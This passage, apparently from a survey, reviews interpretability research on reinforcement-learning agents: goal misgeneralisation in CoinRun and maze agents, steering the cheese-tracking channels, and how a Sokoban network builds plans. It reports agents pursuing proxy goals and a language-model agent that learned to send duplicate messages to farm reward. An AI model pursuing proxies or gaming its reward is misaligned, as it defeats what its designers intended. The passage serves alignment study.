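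The difference between the two games may come from how the agent should respond to the objects. In CoinRun, the agent should approach coins and avoid buzzsaws, so confusing them would hurt its performance. In Heist, the agent should walk towards each key when its turn comes, and the same navigation works for all of them. A network could reuse one set of channels for "the thing to reach next" and vary only how strongly they activate. If so, level diversity alone is not enough to predict what the readable units will be, because they also depend on which objects call for different actions.

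None of these studies traces the weights all the way from the pixels to a detector. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) tries to make that easier by changing the network to use bilinear layers, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of passing one sum through a ReLU. For example, a unit that computes (x₁ + x₂) · (x₁ − x₂) outputs x₁² − x₂² for every input, so its behaviour can be read directly from its weights.

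The proposed method trains a linear probe for a concept, finds the main channel directions the probe relies on, then uses the preceding layer's weights to find which inputs produce them. A bilinear version of IMPALA matched the ordinary one on the easy levels of four ProcGen games, including Maze and Heist, so the change does not necessarily reduce performance. But using the bilinear version requires training a new agent, which may not detect a buzzsaw in the same way as the agent whose weights the OpenAI researchers edited.

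## How a network represents the goal it pursues

OpenAI's CoinRun agent has a channel that detects coins, and coins raise its value estimate, but these facts don't show that it pursues coins. In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that only runs right and avoids obstacles will reach it. When the coin is somewhere else, OpenAI's agent runs past it to the end of the level unless it bumps into the coin on the way.

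### Several targets can earn the same reward

Suppose the corridor agent sees a piece of cheese in cell 4, where the reward is. Three rules fit its training: go right, go to cell 4, and go to the cheese. They choose the same action in every training state and collect the same reward, so the reward does not determine which one the agent learns. The rules choose different actions only if someone moves the cheese. With the cheese in cell 1 and the agent in cell 2, the first two rules send the agent right and the third sends it left.

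Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent plays badly. They argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends on what its network learns most easily. They expect it to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback.

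### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

They trained PPO agents on versions of the ProcGen games, usually with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, then changed one thing:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere within reach | Ran to the end and mostly ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
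| Maze with two objects | Yellow diagonal line | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game, the agent earns a reward only for opening a chest, which uses up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key helped it earn rewards. In the test, half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

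Training on a hundred thousand different layouts did not stop the agents from relying on the goal's usual location, because that location varied too little. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. The maze agents needed more variety, and relied on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Even the CoinRun agent trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see coins would have, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

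*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains formally why a few training levels that distinguish the goal from a proxy may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation. For example, suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, and the proxy and the goal differ in only one level in 1,000. An agent that follows the proxy loses 0.01 on average, and training that only approximately maximises average reward can easily leave such a small loss uncorrected. But the agent's regret on that one level, the gap between the best possible reward and its own, is 10. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible under approximate maximisation of average reward but not under a method that minimises the worst-case expected regret. In grid worlds, existing methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust than random sampling, though they did not always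 find the ideal policy.

### The value head and the policy can have different proxies

Langosco and colleagues also checked what the CoinRun agent's value head had learned. On 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although in a typical episode the value estimate peaked just before the wall. The value head had apparently learned to assign high value to being next to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

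OpenAI's attributions explained only the value head, so even accurate attributions could mislead readers about where the policy steers the agent.

To distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R, here the squares of a grid. The second runs over "devices" d, fixed rules that choose a move from the type of cell directly ahead. η is the initial weight of each goal or device. The probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for scripted paths that led reliably to the old goal square, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

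This test uses only behaviour, and its result depends on which devices it includes. A rule that uses information from only one cell ahead is a weak alternative, so a path can look goal-directed by comparison even if the network contains nothing a researcher would recognise as a goal.

### When the maze agent goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese confined to a region in the top right of the maze. The region ranged from one square to 15 by 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the network trained with a 5 by 5 region. This network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it receives the whole maze as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image.

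With the cheese anywhere in the maze, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner and occasionally to neither. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. They then tried to predict the outcome from three distances:

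| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| All except decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| All except decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was short. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a longer account the team published online in 2023, shows the agent making a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but refusing a two-square detour in another maze where the cheese was further from the corner.

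The effect of the cheese's straight-line distance from the decision square is more surprising, because only the walking distance affects the discounted reward. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps activate the network's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and its effect was absent or reversed in four of the 13 networks they compared. The corner's effect was present in all 13. The two remaining networks, trained with the cheese in the smallest regions, did not pursue cheese outside the top right of the maze.

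### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with 16 by 16 activations, for a total of 32,768. The researchers moved the cheese around and looked for channels whose positive activations moved with it. They found 11, including channel 55, which they used in most of their later experiments.

To find out whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the activations of all 11 with values from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the network's actions. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was elsewhere. The network therefore uses the channels mainly for the cheese's position, but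 they also carry some other information that affects its actions.

A second test measured the average change in the action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes:

| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere. But the difference is modest, and the longer account describes it as weaker than expected. This may be because the researchers happened to select channels that strongly influence actions in general.

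### Redirecting the agent

The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 alone. The agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the shortest path to each square, multiplied the probabilities of the n correct actions along it and corrected for the length of the path:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

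In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These figures are not the share of trips that succeeded. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3 per cent of the time, rising to 2.6 per cent at 0.695. The agent could still reach the square after a pause or a wrong turn, but P doesn't count that as a success.

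Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese, as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Redirection was less reliable in larger mazes and for targets further from the path between the agent's starting point, at the bottom left, and the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in the cheese channels from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. Some of the apparent success in the upper right comes from the agent's existing tendency to go there, but the edits raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance from its usual path.

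Another intervention used the whole layer. With the agent at the starting square, the researchers recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Random changes of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect was specific to the vector. Adding the vector had no effect.

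The cheese vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. This suggests that subtracting the vector mostly hides cheese at one location rather than weakening a general attraction to cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

### Does tracking the cheese amount to having a goal?

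Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as goal representations. A reader commenting on the longer account asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might simply encode where the cheese is. The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole chain of computation that attracts the agent to a place, and that channel 55 is part of that chain.

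The reader seems to be right about the channel. An agent trained to avoid cheese would also need the cheese's position, just as the CoinRun agent needs to detect buzzsaws. The later weights determine whether the agent moves toward or away from a position. The team writes that it does not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

The redirection experiments still show that the network does more than record the cheese's position, because its later layers can turn a signal at an arbitrary spot into a route to that spot, at least in part of the maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which it pursues. This description fits the network's behaviour better than a single goal of reaching the cheese or the corner, but with enough contexts it could fit almost any behaviour.

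### Learned heuristics without a goal

Alternatively, the network may have learned many small rules that each favour a direction in certain situations, without representing a destination. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, from July 2023, offers some support for this. It finds channels in the same network's last convolutional layer that are associated with particular directions.

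The clearest example is channel 121. When the cheese was in the top right 5 by 5 region and the channel's activations added up to more than 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the path usually didn't lead up from decision squares with activations above that total, but the agent still went up in about 95 per cent of such cases.

As a causal test, the experimenter put the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes and set channel 121 to zero. The agent then found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent before. This shows that the channel pushes the agent up. It is weaker evidence about goals. Moving up is rarely useful when the cheese is at the bottom, so any edit that made the agent less likely to move up might have helped. The post suggests that many such components each push the agent towards an action and that the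 final layers add up their effects.

Direction channels near the output don't show whether a network represents a destination, because a network that does must also convert it into a move such as "up" or "right". To find out, researchers need to determine what activates those channels.

In some systems, the goal would be easier to locate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a world model, which predicts how the world changes, and a reward model, which predicts how much reward each outcome brings. The agent's goal would be in the reward model, and improving the world model could make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. The maze network has no separate reward model to inspect.

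One experiment that could help separate the two explanations would be to change the route while keeping the target. The ProcGen mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. Researchers could open a second route to the target and then block the first. An agent with a destination should switch to the second route, while one with a collection of local rules would probably fail in unfamiliar layouts.

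Another experiment would connect the two studies of this network by editing the cheese channels in the middle and recording the direction channels at the end. If the network has a common target, channel 121 and the other direction channels should all change to match the new route from every square. If it has only separate rules, those rules should agree in familiar situations and conflict elsewhere.

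Tracing the computation through the weights would give even stronger evidence that a network represents a goal. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that a network that plays Sokoban has weights that extend plans backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the boxes. That computation is hard to describe without mentioning a target.

### Agents with several possible targets

The Heist agent, which collects keys in a fixed order, shows more directly how a network selects a destination. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, it could have walked straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. As in the keys-and-chests game, the agent kept collecting keys, which had been useful only as a means to the reward.

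*how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that strongly negative activations in the agent's last convolutional layer mark the areas it still has to visit. After the agent collects an object, the activations around that spot rise to nearly zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 during an episode. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of a cross-shaped environment to zero, the agent went into the fourth arm every time, although all four were open and regardless of which objects the zeroed arms contained.

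The effect of setting these activations to zero is good causal evidence for a signal that marks places worth visiting, regardless of what is there. Zero is within the activations' normal range, so the edit is less artificial than many others. The signal is closer to representing a destination than a local rule would be, but the agent's tendency to go to the blue key looks more like a habit left over from training.

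A cruder edit, adding 4.8 to every activation in the same layer, also redirected the agent, making it choose the green key first 94 per cent of the time. This is possibly because the edit imitates a later stage of the game, when fewer areas remain. Subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key in 52 per cent of trials, which this explanation does not predict. In an earlier layer, a small positive change worked best for directing the agent to the red key.

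In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about language models that act as agents. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a written map of a grid and asked it to navigate to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the one with a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time.

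Probes could recover a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The probes had to be non-linear, so they may have computed part of the map themselves. Even a perfect map wouldn't explain why the useless key attracts the agent, because the goal's location doesn't determine what else the agent is drawn to.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a language model trained to play a game with other agents. The model received 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases, so it learned to send duplicates. Sparse autoencoder features helped the researchers notice this, and they then found that the model had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

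An agent that pursued only the reward would have no reason to write duplicate diary entries. The duplicates make more sense if training strengthened a general tendency to repeat text, which then spread to a similar activity. A correction for one screen spreads in much the same way to other screens that activate the same units. The result comes from a few training runs in one environment, and the researchers acknowledge that they have largely not tested whether the features cause the behaviour.

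## How a Sokoban agent stores and builds plans

Nobody has traced how the maze agent's network turns the cheese's position into a route. Researchers have come much closer with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. They have identified what most of its channels represent and found weights that extend a route square by square.

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner stays there, so if the corner isn't a target, the player can no longer finish the level. An agent that always goes for the nearest reward often gets stuck this way, so Sokoban is a common test of planning. The standard levels are 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, with four boxes and four targets. Their difficulty is graded as unfiltered, medium or hard.

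### A network that repeats its layers

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in game model or search procedure. They gave it a general-purpose network called DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. Most later studies examine DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick". The network therefore performs nine layers of computation per move with only three layers of weights.

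Unlike the CoinRun agent, this network has a memory. Each layer keeps a hidden state of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid the size of the board. Every square of the board thus has its own 96 activations, 32 in each layer. A layer updates its hidden state h in two steps:

c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h ← o ⊙ tanh(c)

Here c is a second memory grid, the cell state, and ⊙ again multiplies entry by entry. The layer computes the gates i, j, f and o by applying 3 by 3 filters to the encoded picture of the board, the output of the layer below and its own previous hidden state. The gates f and j lie between 0 and 1, so a j near 0 keeps new information out of the cell state. The gates i and o lie between −1 and 1, so the hidden state can be negative, unlike the output of a ReLU. Negative values are important when a route runs into a wall.

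The last layer's output also feeds into the first layer at the next tick. After the final tick, a fully connected layer passes the result to a policy head and a value head.

### Behavioural signs of planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new layouts, to learn from relatively little data and to play better when it has more time to compute. The table gives the percentage of new unfiltered levels that several agents solved:

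| Agent | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Memory laid out like the board | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network without memory | 14 | 96 |
| I2A | Simulates the future with a learned model | 21 | 84 |
| 1D LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid layout | 5 | 74 |
| VIN | Imitates the structure of a planning algorithm | 12 | 56 |

To give the agent more time, researchers show it the opening position several times and ignore the moves it chooses. These repetitions are called thinking steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for about 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. The network has 1.29 million parameters, fewer than the standard Atari network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a study of the same network that appeared at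 a 2026 conference, lists the percentage of levels it solved:

| Levels | No thinking steps | Six thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Medium | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| Hard | 42.8 | 49.7 |

Thinking steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. The solve rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

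Planning would produce these gains, but extra ticks might also help simply by giving information about a distant wall time to reach the box, since a 3 by 3 filter passes information only between neighbouring squares. Researchers had to look inside the network to rule this out.

### Decoding a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

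After a DRC(3,3) agent had trained for 250 million steps, linear probes were trained to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later in the episode, so they can't be read from the board alone.

Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square of one layer, but it still did far better than a probe given the raw contents of the same square. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

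When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some examples, a longer route replaced one that ran into an obstacle. The researchers chose these examples by hand, but they also found that, averaged over 1,000 episodes, the probes became steadily better at predicting the agent's later moves during five thinking steps (15 ticks).

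To test whether the agent uses the plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of trials when the route was for the agent to walk and in 80.6 per cent when it was for a box. Random directions of similar size worked in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials, respectively. The walking figure for random directions had a standard deviation of 37.9 points across sets, so the box test is more convincing.

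Taufeeque and colleagues made a harder test on ordinary difficult levels. They changed the activations h by the smallest amount that would raise the probe's output to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

where p is the probe's weight vector. For example, if p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (1, 0), the output is 0.6. To raise it to 2, the formula adds 1.4 times p, which gives (1.84, 1.12).

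Changing a box's direction in this way produced the intended move in 49.3 per cent of cases. In many of the failures, the intended push would have spoiled the level. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Changing the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent when any of the three alternatives counted.

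The low figures for the agent's direction seem to contradict the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues found. Much of the difference probably comes from the levels used. In the walking test, the agent had to cross the board before reaching any box, while on ordinary levels it is often pushing one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found that the channels for the agent's movement affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box.

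### Pacing at the start of a level

The agent sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to the same square without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points per step but earns 10 for finishing a level, so a two-step loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by about 2 percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training encourages these loops because the network keeps computing while the agent walks.

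Researchers recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared steps inside loops with steps from the same stage of other episodes. The box probe was less accurate when a loop began, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false predictions) of 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in the other episodes. Its score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them. The two distributions overlap, so some loops may be accidental.

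Interventions gave stronger evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also retrained the network with the option of doing nothing. The lower the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the agent chose it, while the total number of looping and idle steps stayed roughly constant.

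Probes show that the plan is often still incomplete when the agent moves in loops. An observer who knew only the rules and rewards would probably call these moves wasted. This is one of the few cases in which decoding a network's activations has explained a puzzling habit and the explanation has held up under several interventions.

### One level, step by step

None of these probe studies shows how the weights build the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* takes that next step. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of their DRC(3,3) and found that many record the plan directly, without any need for a probe:

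| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
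| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in all. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active on every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. (Some channels use negative values for this, and many are shifted by a square, which the researchers corrected for.)

A small level shows how the channels work together. It is simplified, but it has the same choice of routes as one of the study's own examples. A room of 4 by 4 squares has a wall in the middle, a box near the top left and a target at the bottom right. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. The table shows which movement channel should be active on each square once the network has found both routes:

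| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | | | | |
| **Row 2** | | Box: down or right | Right | Down |
| **Row 3** | | Down | Wall | Down |
| **Row 4** | | Right | Right | Target |

The network starts both routes from their two ends, the box and the target. The encoder, which processes the picture before the recurrent layers, has no ReLUs, so the researchers could multiply its filters with those of a gate to get a single 9 by 9 filter that shows directly which colours excite a channel. Some of these filters respond to boxes and activate movement channels on the box's square, in our level "down" and "right". Others respond to targets and activate the channels on squares from which a push would put a box on the target. In our level, these are "right" in row 4, column 3, and "down" in row 3, column 4.

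The recurrent filters then lengthen these beginnings. The study calls them plan extension kernels (a kernel is another name for a filter). In simplified form, the update for "right" along one row is

R(x) ← R(x) + w · R(x − 1) + w · R(x + 1) − B(x)

where x is the column, w is a positive weight and B(x) is large where the route must stop, such as at a wall or target. The term with x − 1 carries the route forwards from the box, and the term with x + 1 carries it backwards from the target. Other kernels pass activation from one direction to another, which lets the route turn a corner. These have smaller weights, so the network tends to continue straight until something blocks the way. In our level, "down" spreads from the box to row 3, "right" spreads backwards from the target to row 4, column 2, and the two segments join.

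Suppose there were a second wall in row 3, column 4, so that only the left-hand route was open. The right-hand route would spread from the box to the top right corner and then meet the wall, where the encoder produces a negative value. The extension kernels carry negative values just as they carry positive ones, so the negative value would spread back along the route, weakening the plan square by square until "right" faded at the box. The study compares this to backtracking in an ordinary search program.

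The researchers observed this pruning on a 20 by 20 level, where a route growing backwards from the target ran into a dead end. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the route continued straight through the wall and the network failed to find the correct route. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9 per cent for channels that store the next few moves. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, which may explain the lower figure.

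With both routes open, the box's square has two active channels, and the agent can push only one way. Here the weights between directions matter. Each short-term movement channel strengthens itself and weakens the others on the same square, so a small lead grows. The study calls this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Suppose that at each update a channel's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half of its rival's:

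| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

In the study's example, "down" won within the first two time steps, partly because its connection to itself was slightly stronger. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

Finally, the network turns the plan into a move. The agent must stand above a box to push it down, so an "agent down" channel copies the "box down" channel shifted one square up. Four other channels pick out the move that applies at the agent's current square, and another four spread that move over the whole board. The fully connected layer takes these last four as input. After the move, the encoder detects the agent and box in their new positions and erases the completed part of the plan.

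Some plans require two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel, which covers moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead and is not subject to the winner-takes-all competition. While the earlier push is pending, its channel keeps the j gate of the competing short-term channel near zero. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the gate opens and the later push moves into that short-term channel.

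### Testing the account

To test whether path channels hold the plan over time, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. The network could still recompute each channel from the current board and the other channels. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To control for the number of channels, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels. The other channels still matter because they include the eight that carry the next action, but erasing them does less damage because the network can recompute that action at every step.

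They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the earlier probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
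| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The highest figures are weak evidence about planning, because those channels sit just before the output. Reading the channels directly was much better than using a probe for the agent's movement, but only slightly better for boxes, where the margins of error overlap. The researchers think the probes performed worse because they also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

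The 21 unlabelled channels may still contain part of the plan. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the visible objects, first alone and then together with the agent's future moves. Adding the future moves raised the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.66 for box-movement channels and from 0.16 to 0.40 for unlabelled channels. The unlabelled channels' role might be hard to name because they mix several parts of the plan.

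The kernels are also less tidy than the account suggests. The clear patterns are averages over many filters, and an average can show what the filters have in common while hiding other things they do. Some individual filters match the ideal pattern, but most do not, though according to the study many of these are only shifted or include an extra square or two.

Researchers put the account to a more demanding test by using it to try to improve the network. On boards much larger than 10 by 10, the activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, so a long route never reaches its box. The researchers reasoned that stronger recurrent weights would sustain the route, and scaling up those weights let the network solve a 40 by 40 level. The study's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4 on a 40 by 40 level.

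The scaling supports the general idea that routes fail because their activations fade. It is weaker evidence for the specific kernels, because the researchers scaled all the weights that update the hidden state from other hidden states, and scaling only the kernels of the path channels didn't work as well. The network also needed a new output stage for large boards, and the one Taufeeque and colleagues had built from probes agreed with the original on only 77.9 per cent of moves.

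Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each. Most of the networks also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. In the original network, this pattern appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the total.

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The researchers have traced an important part of the computation through the weights, which no study of the CoinRun or maze agents has done, but they can't yet predict every move.

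### Has the network learned a model of the game?

A transition model predicts the state that follows from a given state and action. Model-free agents by definition lack one, unlike most planning programs, but *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that this agent has learned part of one. The kernels for "right" shift activation one square to the right, just as pushing a box right moves it one square. Walls produce negative values that stop the route, which matches the rule that a box cannot be pushed into a wall.

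The claim that the network has a partial model seems fair. The kernels match the rules of the game in both respects, and the network plans through walls when researchers remove the negative values. But a full model would have to predict the whole board, including which squares the agent could still reach after three pushes of one box and whether another box was now in the way. The kernels the study describes mainly follow one route at a time.

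The architecture also makes this kind of model unusually easy to learn. The hidden state has the same layout as the board, a 3 by 3 filter connects neighbouring squares, and every move in Sokoban covers one square. The same filter applies to every square, so the network has to learn each shift only once. The agent whose memory had no grid layout solved 74 per cent of levels, compared with 99 per cent for DRC(3,3), which suggests that the grid helps a lot. A single small filter couldn't represent what an action does in a game where actions have delayed or irregular effects.

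### The mesa-optimiser claim

A mesa-optimiser is a learned system that pursues a goal by internal search. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, out of concern that the system's goal might differ from the one its designers trained it for. A 2024 post by the FAR AI team, *Pacing Outside the Box*, called the DRC agent a mesa-optimiser before anyone had traced its kernels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims to settle whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist.

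Whether the network searches depends on how search is defined. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined it as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense, because they found no representation of a plan's value and because the benefit of extra thinking time on a level did not correlate with how much work a standard search program needed to solve it.

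The later study supplies some of what was missing by showing that the network develops competing routes and that the winner-takes-all mechanism selects between them. It is doubtful, though, that the network evaluates the routes. The study likens the strength of a route's activations to a value function, but in one experiment the two corresponded only loosely. The researchers started the network with two nearly complete routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

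Since the agent loses 0.1 points per step, a planner that maximised reward would have taken the short route both times. The network seems instead to select whichever route connects first or most strongly. In ordinary play, where the network builds routes from scratch, that is usually the shorter one. The study describes this as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. The network could equally be following a procedure that finds a workable route without maximising any quantity.

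*a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier post from the same line of research, describes a small network that can connect any two points in a maze. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" but adds that its range of possible goals is too limited to tell us much about more capable systems. A similar description seems to fit the Sokoban agent. Its task is more complex, because it has to coordinate four boxes and avoid irreversible mistakes, but its goal is also narrow. The filters that begin routes respond to the colour of a target, and the interventions change the route a box takes without giving the network a different goal.

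The agent is thus a mesa-optimiser in a weak sense, because it builds and selects plans internally to reach an outcome. These experiments are not evidence that a trained network will acquire a general ability to search and apply it to a goal of its own, and they do not show a harmful mismatch between the learned goal and the intended one. Researchers could look for a mismatch as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun, for example by training the agent on levels where every target touches a wall, then moving the targets into the open. If routes began to grow from squares beside the walls, researchers could see the wrong goal in the path channels before the agent moved.

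### Other networks and later work

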